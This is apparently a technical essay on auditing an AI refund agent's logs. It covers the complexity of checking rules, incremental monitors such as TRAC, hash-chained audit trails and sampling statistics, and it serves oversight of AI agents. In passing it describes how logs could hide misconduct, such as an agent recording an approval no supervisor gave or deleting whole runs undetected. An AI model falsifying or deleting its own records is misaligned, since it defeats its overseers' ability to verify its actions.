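Some rules involve more than two records. For example, a rule might forbid any three employee accounts from together holding every permission on a list. An auditor can note which permissions each account lacks, and three accounts break the rule if no permission is missing from all three. Finding three such accounts is the three-way version of the orthogonal vectors problem. According to the hypothesis in *A Structural Investigation of the Approximability of Polynomial-Time Problems* (2022), no method for the k-way version is much faster than trying all Nᵏ combinations of k records out of N. Trying every combination of three records out of 10 million would take about 5,000 years at a billion combinations a second.

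Fraud patterns often consist of exact links instead, such as two accounts that use the same device. Database researchers call a search for such a pattern a conjunctive query, because it joins all its conditions with "and". Chandra and Merlin (1977), in *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases*, proved that answering these queries is NP-complete when both the query and the database can grow. A long query can describe a fraud ring of k linked accounts, and finding such rings is NP-complete.

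Chandra and Merlin also note that queries are usually far shorter than the database, so simplifying a query before running it may be worthwhile even if that takes a long time. They give an example with six variables and nine conditions, which the obvious method answers in about n⁶ steps, where n is the number of items the variables range over. Such a query could check whether every account in one group of three links to every account in a second group of three. It doesn't require the accounts to be different, so if any account a links to an account b, a can fill all three places in the first group and b all three in the second. The query is therefore equivalent to checking for a single link. Chandra and Merlin prove that every conjunctive query has a shortest equivalent, which is unique apart from the names of its variables. An auditor who wants six different accounts has to add that condition,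 which rules out this simplification.

The time it takes to search for a fixed pattern depends on the pattern's shape. Suppose the fraud team is looking for an account with a chargeback (a payment that the customer's bank reversed) that is linked to a second account, which is linked to a third that received a large refund. If one account has 10,000 links, it is in the middle of about 100 million chains, and a program that lists them all will be slow. Yannakakis's method, introduced in *Algorithms for Acyclic Database Schemes* (1981), avoids listing the chains. It first marks the accounts that are linked to an account with a large refund. Then it marks the accounts linked to any of those and checks whether one of them had a chargeback. Each step reads the table of links once.

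This approach works for acyclic patterns, which the program can evaluate piece by piece without storing how it reached each record. A ring of three accounts is cyclic. To check whether a chain returns to its starting point, the program must store where the chain started, which a simple mark on an account does not record.

Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh describe an easy test for whether a pattern is acyclic. The test repeatedly deletes every variable that occurs in only one condition, and every condition whose variables all occur in another condition. The pattern is acyclic if nothing is left. The chain disappears completely, while in the ring every account occurs in two conditions and neither deletion applies. For an acyclic pattern, Suciu (2026) gives a running time proportional to the size of the input for a yes-or-no answer, and to the size of the input plus the output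 for a complete list of matches. Other methods, for nearly acyclic patterns, use a measure called "width", which *Skew Strikes Back* (2016) describes as how far a query is from being acyclic.

Koutris and colleagues report that no mainstream database system uses Yannakakis's algorithm. In one set of experiments, the algorithm sped up the slowest queries but made queries 2.4 times slower on average, because it reads the tables several times before joining them. Newer versions remove most or all of this overhead. An auditor can run them on an existing database by using a program that rewrites the query as a series of ordinary database commands.

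### Rules about sets of runs

To write hyperproperties such as constraint C, auditors can use HyperLTL, an extension of LTL with variables that stand for whole runs. Let p[π] mean that p holds in run π, and let s₁ to s_d be the attributes that strengthen a claim. Constraint C is then

∀π ∀π′ ((◇refuse[π] ∧ ◇pay[π′]) → ⋁ᵢ (◇sᵢ[π′] ∧ ¬◇sᵢ[π]))

In words, if the agent refuses a claim in one run and pays a claim in another, the paid claim must have at least one favourable attribute that the refused claim lacks (⋁ᵢ means "for at least one i").

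*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) gives an example from an academic conference management system. Authors could see a table of their submissions, in which papers with unannounced decisions had the status "pending". In the session column, some of these papers had "not yet assigned" and others had nothing. Among papers whose results were already public, the accepted one had "not yet assigned" and the rejected one had nothing. Authors could therefore work out the unannounced decisions by comparing rows. Each row looks harmless by itself, so checking one row at a time would not have found the leak.

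Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner also discuss observational determinism, the rule that two runs with the same inputs throughout must have the same outputs. The rule has two run variables, but a program can group the runs by their inputs to check it without comparing every pair. For a refund agent, the outputs should be the decisions and not the wording of the replies, because a language model may phrase the same answer differently each time.

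The complexity of checking constraints that span many runs depends on how the log is stored. In a tree format, runs that start with the same events share a branch until they diverge. For a fixed rule, a program can then check the log using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the log's size. This holds even if the rule alternates between "for every run" and "there is a run", as in "for every refused customer with a fraud flag, there is a refused customer with the same claim and no flag".

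As with first-order rules on a single run, the running time is polynomial, but the exponent can increase with each variable. Constraint C is easy by this measure but still takes about N² steps in the worst case.

A more compact format also stores events only once when several runs end with them. Rules that use only "for every" remain easy to check, but one change from "for every" to "there is" makes the problem coNP-complete, so checking for a violation is NP-complete. With no limit on the number of such changes, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is hard because a small compressed log can represent a huge number of runs. Forty consecutive events with two variants each need only about 80 entries but represent 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², different runs. The retailer can avoid the problem by unpacking its log, because the log contains 10 million runs whatever the format.

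If the rules can grow with the log, checking the log against them is PSPACE-complete for both formats. Checking a full description of a system is much harder, since the time required can exceed a tower of exponentials of any fixed height.

### One order for several agents

Two refund agents share a goodwill budget of $1,000. Both read the balance, then each pays a customer $700 and records a new balance of $300. Each payment is within the budget on its own, but together the agents have spent $1,400.

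*The Serializability of Concurrent Database Updates* (Papadimitriou, 1979) uses a similar example in which two users increase the same counter. The standard test for such errors is whether the log is serializable. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, and a log is serializable if its overall effect is the same as if the transactions had happened one after another in some order. The two agents' log is not serializable, because whichever agent went second would have read a balance of $300.

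Papadimitriou proved that this test is NP-complete. Twenty transactions have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, although the log rules out many of them. If transaction u read a value that v wrote, then v came before u. But if w also wrote to the same field, w came either before v or after u, and the log may not show which. Each such choice can affect others, and a wrong combination implies that a transaction came before itself. The proof uses these choices to represent the true-or-false values of the variables in a SAT formula.

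*On the Complexity of Checking Transactional Consistency* (Biswas and Enea, 2019) examines guarantees weaker than serializability that many databases offer instead. One is causal consistency, which requires that if one transaction may have influenced another, every other transaction observes them in that order. The recorded reads and the order within each session determine which transactions must come first, so a program can put these requirements in a graph and check it for cycles in polynomial time. For serializability, some requirements depend on the order the program is trying to find, so it may have to try many possibilities. The same is true of snapshot isolation, which is slightly weaker than serializability but also NP-complete to check.

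Checking causal consistency takes less computation, but it would not show the retailer that the agents overspent. The two agents' transactions are causally consistent because neither influenced the other. They would violate snapshot isolation, because both agents started from the same balance and then changed it.

Biswas and Enea also show that all these checks take polynomial time if the number of sessions is fixed. If each agent has one session, a program only needs to track its position in each session. Three agents with 1,000 transactions each give about 10⁹ possible combinations of positions, and ten give about 10³⁰. However, Biswas and Enea did not encounter the worst case when they tested histories from production databases.

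Better logs make the problem much easier. To use Biswas and Enea's method, an auditor must know which transaction wrote each value that an agent read. The auditor can tell if the store gives every write a unique tag. If the store also numbers the transactions in the order in which they took effect, the auditor can replay them in that order and compare each recorded read with the replayed value. In the budget example, the replayed value is $300, but the second agent read $1,000.

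Without such numbers, an auditor can use a stricter test that runs in polynomial time. Papadimitriou describes several, including one based on two-phase locking, in which a transaction locks the records it uses and acquires no new locks after releasing any. A history that passes is serializable, but one that fails may still be serializable.

Linearizability is a related requirement that adds real time. Each operation must appear to take effect at one moment between its start and its end. *On the complexity of Linearizability* (2014) notes that checking even a single recorded execution is NP-complete, a result that dates to 1997 work by Phillip Gibbons and Ephraim Korach. Timestamps help because they leave only the order of overlapping operations in doubt. If the retailer's agents rarely use the same record at the same time, the checker has few possible orders to search.

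### Statements that must all be true

A refund agent tells a customer on Monday that she will get her refund either on her card or as store credit. On Tuesday it says it can't refund the card because the card has expired. On Wednesday it says the item doesn't qualify for store credit. Any two of these statements are compatible, but the three can't all be true, so an auditor who compares statements only in pairs will miss the contradiction.

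Deciding whether a collection of statements can all be true together is SAT, with the statements as clauses. The problem is NP-complete in general, but it is easy for two common kinds of clauses. One kind has at most two parts, such as "card or store credit", "not the card" or "if there is no receipt, there is no refund". Williams mentions in *Maximum 2-satisfiability* that an algorithm can check these in linear time. The three statements to the customer are all of this kind.

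Horn clauses are the other easy kind. They have the form "if p and q, then r" or "p and q are never both true", with any number of conditions. A program starts with the facts the agent has stated and applies the rules until no new facts follow. The statements are inconsistent only if the program derives a forbidden combination. Most refund policies are probably close to this form, since they consist of conditions and consequences. "Card or store credit" is not a Horn clause, because it allows two alternatives without specifying which applies.

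A few promises that need other kinds of clauses can make the check slower, and in theory they could add more time than a far larger number of ordinary promises. Pǎtraşcu and Williams's *On the possibility of faster SAT algorithms* shows that if a collection of two-part clauses also contains two clauses of any length, checking it in clearly less than quadratic time would improve on the best known SAT algorithms. For Horn clauses with k additional clauses of any length, the corresponding barrier is about the k-th power of the input size.

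Once an auditor has found an inconsistency, the retailer will want to know which statements to withdraw. Finding the largest number of clauses that can be true together is NP-complete, even when every clause has at most two parts. In practice, the auditor can first divide the statements into groups that have nothing in common. For example, promises about one customer's order cannot contradict promises about another's unless both involve the same policy.

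The translation into logic is probably a bigger source of error than the search. If the labeller misses the word "usually" in one message, the translated statements can contradict each other when the originals don't. The auditor also needs to attach dates to the statements, because "we accept returns for 60 days" and "we accept returns for 30 days" may each have been true when the agent said it.

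### Worse treatment of a subgroup

Constraint C concerns individual customers, but an auditor may also want to know whether the agent treats some group worse. Checking only a few groups chosen in advance can miss this. Suppose the retailer has equal numbers of men and women, half of each over 50, and the agent pays all men over 50, all women under 50 and nobody else. It then pays half of the men, half of the women, half of the older customers and half of the younger ones, but refuses every woman over 50.

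Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu call this fairness gerrymandering. If groups are defined by d yes-or-no attributes, each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, so there are 3^d groups. Ten attributes give 59,049 groups, and thirty give about 2 × 10¹⁴.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), they proved that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. The learning task is to find a rule that predicts something slightly better than a trivial guess, if the permitted class contains one, without assuming that any rule is perfect. The connection is easy to see when the agent refuses half of all claims. Suppose a group makes up a share w of customers and has a refusal rate of q. A program that predicts "refused" for everyone in the group and "paid" for everyone else is right with probability

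½ + 2w(q − ½)

If the group is 10% of customers and the agent refuses 70% of them, the prediction is right 54% of the time. Finding a large group with a high refusal rate is therefore equivalent to finding a good prediction of this form.

Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case for almost all interesting classes of groups, so this kind of auditing is too. But Kearns and colleagues point out that machine learning often succeeds at such problems in practice, and the equivalence lets auditors use the same methods. The retailer can train an ordinary classifier to predict refusals from customers' protected attributes, such as age and sex. If the classifier does better than a trivial guess on runs it was not trained on, the agent treats some group differently. Otherwise, the agent may still treat some group differently without the classifier having found it.

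One group may have submitted weaker claims, so a difference in refusal rates does not by itself show a violation. The equivalence also holds for false-positive rates, so the auditor can instead compare how often the agent refuses valid claims from each group, if someone has determined which claims were valid.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which this problem arose. Common methods for making classifiers fair often equalized results for each attribute separately but left substantial differences between combinations of attributes. With ten attributes, the retailer can look for such differences without machine learning. A program can count the payments and refusals for each of the 1,024 combinations in one pass, then add up the counts for all 59,049 groups.

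### Worst-case hardness and actual logs

None of these results shows that a particular retailer's log is hard to check, because the proofs often use unusual inputs constructed to encode a logical puzzle. The results also matter little for small inputs. Checking whether 15 statements are consistent can still be practical even though the general problem is NP-complete, because there may be only a few thousand combinations to try.

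An auditor should still plan for checks that run out of time, and what they can report then depends on the constraint. For constraint C, fraud rings and unfairly treated groups, a violation is easy to confirm once found. If the search stops early, the violations found so far are valid, but there may be others. For serializability and joint consistency, compliance is easy to confirm once the search finds one order of transactions, or one assignment of true and false, that works. If the search stops before finding one, the auditor has no verdict and should report the log as "undecided" rather than compliant.

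In this table, N is the number of records.

| Constraint | Worst-case cost | Easy special case |
|---|---|---|
| No two records may agree on a field (B) | Close to N | All cases |
| No weaker claim may do better (C) | About N² if SETH is true | Few attributes, or many identical claims |
| No pattern of k linked records | NP-complete if the pattern can grow, at most about Nᵏ if it is fixed | Acyclic patterns |
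| Rules about sets of runs | PSPACE-complete if the rule can grow, polynomial for a fixed rule on unpacked runs | Rules that require exact matches |
| Some order explains all reads and writes | NP-complete | Few sessions, or a recorded order |
| All statements can be true together | NP-complete | Horn clauses, or clauses with at most two parts |
| No definable subgroup is treated worse | As hard as agnostic learning | Few attributes |

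## Theory of checking a log as it grows

If the retailer's 200 million events cover one year, the log grows by about 550,000 events a day. A program that rechecks the whole log every night spends more than 99% of its time on events it has already read. An incremental check stores a summary of the old events and updates it as new ones arrive. The size of that summary and the work for each new event depend on the rule being checked.

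### Monitors with a fixed amount of memory

Rules about the past are the easiest to check this way. A program can evaluate □(r → ◆a), the past-time version of constraint A, without waiting for later events, and it only has to store whether the earlier ones included an approval. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu generalized this method in the early 2000s. Their monitors store one bit for each subformula of a past-time LTL rule, recording its value at the previous event. When a new event arrives, the monitor calculates the new values from the event and the stored bits, starting with the smallest subformulas, and overwrites the old ones. A rule with m subformulas takes about m bits of memory and m steps per event, however long the log is.

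The stricter version of constraint A, which requires a new approval after each large refund, needs another past operator. p S q ("p since q") means that q held at some event and p has held at every event after it. With ● for "at the previous event", the rule is

□(r → ●(¬r S a))

The monitor stores the value of ¬r S a as one bit. An approval turns the bit on, and a large refund turns it off. If a supervisor approves at event 11 and the agent makes large refunds at events 14 and 16, the bit is on when the monitor checks the first refund and off when it checks the second, so only the second is a violation.

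One bit for each of 10 million runs comes to 1.25 megabytes. The nightly check can load that file and the day's new events without reading the rest of the log. It has to reread old events if the retailer adds a rule about the past. It also has to reread them if the retailer corrects a mistake in the labeller, because every bit stored since the mistake may be wrong.

### Rewriting the rule after each event

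Rules about the future need a different kind of summary. Alamdari and colleagues use LTL progression, which rewrites the rule after each event into whatever the rest of the run must satisfy. It relies on the same expansion laws as the table that a program fills in backwards, but applies them from the first event to the last:

- A proposition becomes "true" or "false", depending on the event.
- ○p becomes p.
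- □p becomes (p rewritten) ∧ □p.
- ◇p becomes (p rewritten) ∨ ◇p.
- p U q becomes (q rewritten) ∨ ((p rewritten) ∧ (p U q)).

If the result simplifies to "true", every continuation of the run satisfies the rule, and the verdict is "satisfied". If it simplifies to "false", the verdict is "violated". Otherwise the rule is undecided.

Suppose the refund agent also deals with repair shops, and the retailer adds a rule that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives, an example used by Alamdari and colleagues. If i means "a valid invoice arrives" and p means "the agent pays an invoice", the rule is □(i → ◇p). The table shows both rules through four events.

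| Event | Constraint A, rewritten | Verdict | Invoice rule, rewritten | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An invoice arrives | (¬r U a) ∨ □¬r | undecided | ◇p ∧ □(i → ◇p) | undecided |
| 2. A supervisor approves a refund | true | satisfied | ◇p ∧ □(i → ◇p) | undecided |
| 3. The agent refunds $740 | true | satisfied | ◇p ∧ □(i → ◇p) | undecided |
| 4. The agent pays the invoice | true | satisfied | □(i → ◇p) | undecided |

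Event 1 contains neither an approval nor a refund, so constraint A does not change. The approval at event 2 turns ¬r U a into "true", which makes the whole formula "true". If events 2 and 3 were swapped, the refund would turn both halves of the formula into "false" at event 2, and the verdict would be "violated".

For the invoice rule, the invoice adds the obligation ◇p and the payment removes it, but the verdict stays undecided throughout, as it would in any unfinished run. It can't become "violated" because the agent could still pay at the next event, and it can't become "satisfied" because another invoice could arrive and never be paid. The rewritten formula is therefore more useful to an auditor than the verdict, since it shows whether the agent currently owes a payment.

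Once the auditor knows that a run is over, a remaining ◇p is a violation. For an agent that never stops, the retailer needs a deadline, such as 30 days. The rule then fails at the first event timestamped more than 30 days after an invoice that is still unpaid. If weeks could pass without a log entry, the logging software should write one every day so that the monitor can detect a missed deadline.

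In this form, a single payment also settles every outstanding invoice, because p is the same whichever invoice the agent paid. To match payments with invoices, the program has to keep a copy of the obligation for each unpaid invoice, so its memory use grows with the number of unpaid invoices, though not with the length of the log.

### TRAC and its assumptions

Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), combines progression with a labeller. For each event, the labeller determines which propositions are true, and TRAC rewrites the formula and reports a verdict. It also saves every event that changed the formula, as evidence. In the run with the early refund, the evidence against constraint A would be event 2 alone.

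Monitors more commonly use an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that a program builds from the rules in advance. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because operators can add or remove rules without rebuilding anything, and people can read the rewritten formulas.

TRAC has been proved sound. If it reports "violated", no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, and if it reports "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. The proof assumes a labeller that finds every relevant proposition and never reports a false one. The language models tested as labellers got between 77% and 99% of propositions right. Even if 98% of events were labelled correctly, about a third of 20-event runs would contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. A single mistake can hide later violations. For example, if the labeller treats "I'd approve this if we had a photo" as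 an approval, constraint A becomes "true", and no later refund can change that verdict.

A variant called TRAC with Reset restarts the rule after each verdict, so that one wrong label doesn't decide the rest of the run. But this changes what some rules mean. In the four-event run above, the approval satisfies constraint A, the rule starts again at event 3, and the $740 refund counts as a violation even though a supervisor approved it. To avoid this, the retailer could restart the rule only after violations, or use the past-time version, whose monitor already checks each refund separately.

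TRAC can be slow to detect that a violation has become unavoidable. Suppose another department adds the rule □(f → □¬p), which forbids all further payments once a fraud investigation begins (f). If an invoice arrives and an investigation begins before the agent has paid, the rewritten rules include both ◇p and □¬p, which no continuation can satisfy together. But progression only simplifies formulas and doesn't test whether their parts can be true together, so if the agent never pays, the verdict stays undecided.

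Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. They may be more common in a rulebook written by several departments. A program could test after every event whether some continuation of the log satisfies the rewritten rules, but this problem is PSPACE-complete in general. The test should still be fast for a few short rules.

### Logs with missing information

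TRAC needs a truth value for every proposition at every event, and a log can't always supply one. For example, the approval may be in a different system, or a human may have to decide whether a message amounts to an approval. Garg, Jia and Datta developed an algorithm for such logs in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011), mainly with hospital privacy rules in mind. It treats each basic statement as true, false or unknown. A statement may be unknown because it requires human judgement, concerns the future or depends on a record held at another site, or because the log has no entry for some past moment.

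The algorithm, called "reduce", fills in the known values and returns a residual policy containing whatever it could not check. When more information arrives, the program runs reduce on the residual policy instead of starting again.

One example is a rule that when patients request their own records, someone in the records department must answer as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. On day 7, the log contains a single request, which Alice made on day 3 for her medical record. The residual policy is that someone must answer Alice by day 33, and that the original rule applies to all other requests.

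On day 11, Bob from the records department sends Alice a message. The program can confirm the date, the recipient and Bob's role. It can't determine whether the message contains the medical record, or whether the department could already have answered on day 3 or day 7, the two earlier moments in the log, so the new residual policy contains these three questions for a human auditor. The policy also allows for another answer before day 33 in case Bob's was inadequate, and it still covers everyone else's requests.

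Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and that the residual policy gives the same verdict as the original on every later version of the log. They also prove that the residual policy contains only statements that the log leaves open. To ensure that the algorithm finishes, they limit phrases like "for every message" to items that a program can list from the log, such as the messages a hospital has sent.

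They applied the method on paper to HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, which has 84 clauses about transmitting information. They estimated that a program could settle every basic statement in 17 of these clauses and at least 80% of them in another 24. Human judgement plays a larger part in the remaining 43.

The algorithm can still require unnecessary human judgments, because it looks up each statement separately. If a rule reduced to "the claim is valid or the claim is not valid", it would have a human judge whether the claim is valid, even though the rule holds either way.

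For the retailer, the difference between "unknown" and "false" matters most for approvals. If supervisors approve refunds in a separate ticketing system, a program that treats a missing approval as false will report every large refund as a violation. Garg and colleagues' algorithm would instead list the refunds whose approvals someone needs to look up. But a department that never handed over its records would then never be found in violation, so the retailer should set a deadline for resolving each unknown approval.

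The proofs also assume that logs only gain information. If the retailer deletes a customer's messages for privacy reasons, a statement that was true can become unknown again. The retailer should therefore run the check before deleting anything and keep the verdict.

### Keeping a search up to date

Checking constraint B requires a summary that grows with the log. At 8 bytes each, 5 million refunded invoice numbers take up at least 40 megabytes, though checking each new refund takes only one lookup. For patterns that join several records, the work per event can grow too.

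In 2017, Christoph Berkholz, Jens Keppeler and Nicole Schweikardt identified which conjunctive queries a program can keep up to date in constant time as records are added and removed. For a query with a yes-or-no answer, every two variables must either have no condition in common, or one must occur in every condition where the other occurs.

Constraint B passes this test. Its pattern is "payment x refunds invoice i, and payment y refunds invoice i". The invoice occurs in both conditions, and each payment occurs in only one. Conjunctive queries can't express that x and y are different payments, but the program can count the refunds of each invoice instead.

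A harder rule might forbid links between an account with an open chargeback and an account that received a large refund in the last 30 days. The pattern has three conditions:

- x has an open chargeback
- x is linked to y
- y received a large refund in the last 30 days

Here x occurs in the top two conditions and y in the bottom two. Both occur in the link, but each also occurs in a condition where the other does not, so the pattern fails the test. The pattern is acyclic, so Yannakakis's method can check it quickly on a fixed log, but keeping the answer current as the log grows is difficult.

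For a pattern like this, Berkholz, Keppeler and Schweikardt proved that the number of steps per change must be close to n, the number of accounts, in the worst case. Their proof assumes a conjecture about online matrix-vector multiplication, which Monika Henzinger and three colleagues published in 2015. In this problem, a program receives a table of zeros and ones with n rows and n columns, then n lists of n zeros and ones, one at a time. It must multiply the table by each list before it sees the next. The obvious method takes n² steps per list, or n³ in total. The conjecture is that no method takes only n^(3−ε) steps for any ε > 0. If the program could see all the lists in advance, it could use fast matrix multiplication, which takes fewer than n³ steps.

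The retailer's rule corresponds most clearly to an equally hard version of the problem, in which two lists arrive in each round. One marks some rows, the other marks some columns, and the program must determine whether any marked row has a 1 in a marked column. This is the retailer's question if the table records which accounts are linked, the marked rows are accounts with chargebacks, and the marked columns are accounts with refunds. Each round changes at most 2n marks, so n rounds involve at most 2n² changes. If each change took n^(1−ε) steps, the total would be about n^(3−ε), which would contradict the conjecture.

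The bound applies only because the marks can disappear. If refunds never expired, the program could go through an account's links once, at its first large refund, and record the refund at each linked account. Opening or closing a chargeback would then take a single lookup, and the total work would be proportional to the number of links. When chargebacks close and refunds expire, the program may have to go through the same links repeatedly. This is often still fast enough, because an account with 10,000 links takes 10,000 steps per change, or a hundredth of a second at a million steps per second.

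Constraint C is hard to check even if the log only grows. A program that needed clearly fewer than N steps for each new run could check a whole log in clearly fewer than N² steps by adding the runs one at a time. If SETH is true, no program can check a whole log that fast when claims have many attributes. Spreading the comparisons over the year still helps the retailer. With about 27,000 new runs a day and 10 million stored ones, the nightly comparison takes less than five minutes at a billion comparisons per second, whereas a full check of the log takes 14 hours.

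### Proof that nobody changed old entries

An incremental check doesn't reread old entries, so it won't detect later changes to them. Cryptographic hashes can expose such changes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If anyone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes a small open-source package that keeps such a chain of an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals. But whoever holds the chain can delete a day's entries and recompute all the later hashes, and the chain will still look intact. To rule this out, an outside witness has to store the number of entries and the latest hash at regular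 intervals.

Chains are also a slow way to prove that a single entry is genuine. If the witness stored a hash in December and an auditor asks about a refund from January, the retailer has to supply a hash for every event in between, which can come to almost 6.4 gigabytes for 200 million events.

A hash tree makes this proof much shorter. The program hashes each event, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left, the root. For four events with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is

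H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that event 3 is in the log, the retailer supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The auditor hashes event 3, combines the result with h₄, combines that with H(h₁, h₂), and compares the final hash with the root the witness stored. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 200 million events needs about 28 hashes, or 896 bytes, because 2²⁸ is about 268 million.

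Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how to use hash trees for a growing log on a computer that the auditor doesn't trust. With their design, the operator can prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. The proof is short because a completed part of the tree never changes, so the auditor can calculate the root hashes of both trees from a few shared hashes. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of proof. Auditors also need to compare the roots they receive, because an operator could otherwise show different versions of the log to different people.

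A hash tree can't show whether an entry was true when recorded. If the agent records an approval that no supervisor gave, the tree preserves the false entry, and constraint A appears satisfied. The tree also can't reveal a refund that nobody recorded.

### Proposals for agent audit trails

Several proposals from 2026 apply these techniques to AI agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a record format with a hash chain instead of a tree. Each session has its own chain, whose first record contains no earlier hash. If the retailer treated each run as a session, the chains would be short and easy to verify. But somebody could delete an entire run without breaking any chain, so the retailer would also need an independent count of its runs.

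Sharif's format has a field that shows whether the software wrote a record before, during or after the action. If the software refuses a decision or passes it to a human, the record must come before the action, because a later record doesn't prove that the check happened in time. The field is only as reliable as the software that fills it in, so timestamps from an outside service are better evidence. Sharif recommends these for systems with higher trust levels.

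For privacy, the format can store hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text. An auditor can't read a refund amount from a hash, so the retailer has to keep the original somewhere else. The auditor can then use the hash to confirm that the original is unchanged.

Who writes the records matters as much as the format. In AGTP-LOG, a proposal by Hood (2026), the operator of the log signs each entry, so the agent can't forge the log by itself, but it could still send the operator false information. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) has the user, the agent and each outside service keep their own records and connect them with shared identifiers. If the agent records a $740 refund, the auditor can look for the payment company's record of it. A match is some evidence that the entry is true, as long as the payment company's record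 doesn't just repeat what the agent reported.

TRACE, which is unrelated to TRAC, uses processor security features to certify which software, policies and tools an agent ran with. The Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would oversee the specification, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. TRACE could show that the approved version of the refund agent was running, but not that its decisions were right.

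The proposals by Sharif, Hood, and Kühlewind and Birkholz are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and they expire within six months. Hood's May version was due to expire on 27 November 2026. Sharif's current version expires in February 2027, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's in March.

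*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposes an IETF working group to define a common model for audit records and a way to pass audit information between services. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a first meeting in July 2026. A session took place later that year in San Francisco, where identifying AI agents was a recurring theme, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). The IETF scheduled half an hour to discuss the group's scope and charter and allowed no presentations of specific solutions, so a common format will probably not be ready soon.

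## What a sample of the log can and cannot show

Programs can check constraints A and B on every record, so the retailer doesn't need to sample for them. For constraint D, a person or a language model has to read each conversation. Reading a random sample takes much less work than reading the whole log, but it supports only some of the conclusions that a full check would.

### A sample without violations

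Suppose an auditor picks n runs at random, reads them and finds no violation of D. If a share p of all runs are violations, each sampled run is compliant with probability 1 − p. All n are compliant with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The auditor looks for the value of p at which only 5% of samples would contain no violation:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

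If the violation rate were above about 3/n, a random sample of n runs would have less than a 5% chance of containing no violations. A sample with no violations therefore puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n. To exclude a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, the auditor has to read about 300,000 runs without finding a violation.

The size of the log doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of 300,000 runs gives the same limit whether it is 3% of the log, as it is for the retailer, or 0.03% of a log with a billion runs. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for sampling in financial audits, also states that the number of items has "virtually no effect" on the sample size unless the population is very small. At $1 per million tokens, having a language model read the 300,000 runs would cost about $14,000, compared with $478,000 for the retailer's whole log.

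Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is common in medicine. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

If the auditor finds one violation, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if they find two, it rises to about 6.3/n. One violation in 300,000 runs would give a limit of about 1 in 63,000.

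With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the retailer's log could still contain 100 violations. The limit also applies only to the log as a whole. Only about 25,000 of the 300,000 sampled runs come from December, so the limit for that month alone is about 1 in 8,000. This matters if the retailer updated the agent in December. An auditor who cares about a particular month, language or type of customer needs a large enough sample from that group.

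The 95% means that if the true rate is above the limit, at most 5% of samples will be clean. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, although the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a 2023 study by the UK's audit regulator, reports that auditors interpret confidence levels in roughly that way. To calculate that probability, the auditor would also have to state how likely each rate was before anyone read the sample.

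### Finding a particular run

A sample can show that violations are rare, but it is a poor way to find them. If only one of the 10 million runs is a violation, a 3% sample has a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor has to read 95% of the log. If the log contains k violations and the auditor samples a fraction f of it, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Violations among 10 million runs | Runs to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Share of the log |
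|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 million | 95% |
| 10 | 2.6 million | 26% |
| 100 | 295,000 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.03% |

Finding one violation is also much easier than finding all of them. A 3% sample contains on average 3% of the violations, however many there are. A few thousand runs may be enough for the retailer to learn whether forbidden promises are widespread, but to contact every customer who received one, it needs some way to search the whole log.

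### Rules that connect several runs

Sampling works much worse when a violation consists of two records, because the auditor only sees it if both are in the sample. A 3% sample of refunds keeps 3% × 3% = 0.09% of all pairs. Suppose the agent refunded 1,000 invoices twice. The sample will contain both refunds for 0.9 of these invoices on average, and there is a 41% chance that it contains no such pair. If a 3% sample shows no violations, the auditor can rule out more than about 100 single-run violations, but there could still be about 3,300 double refunds.

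Election auditors have a similar problem. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) analyses a method in which auditors draw paper ballots at random and compare each one with the voting machine's record for the number the machine printed on it. If several ballots carry the same number, some records may match no ballot, and a cheater could use those records to change the result. The auditors therefore also check their sample for repeated numbers. A sample of k ballots contains about k²/2 pairs, so the necessary sample grows only with the square root of the total number of ballots. This is the same effect as in the "birthday paradox", where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

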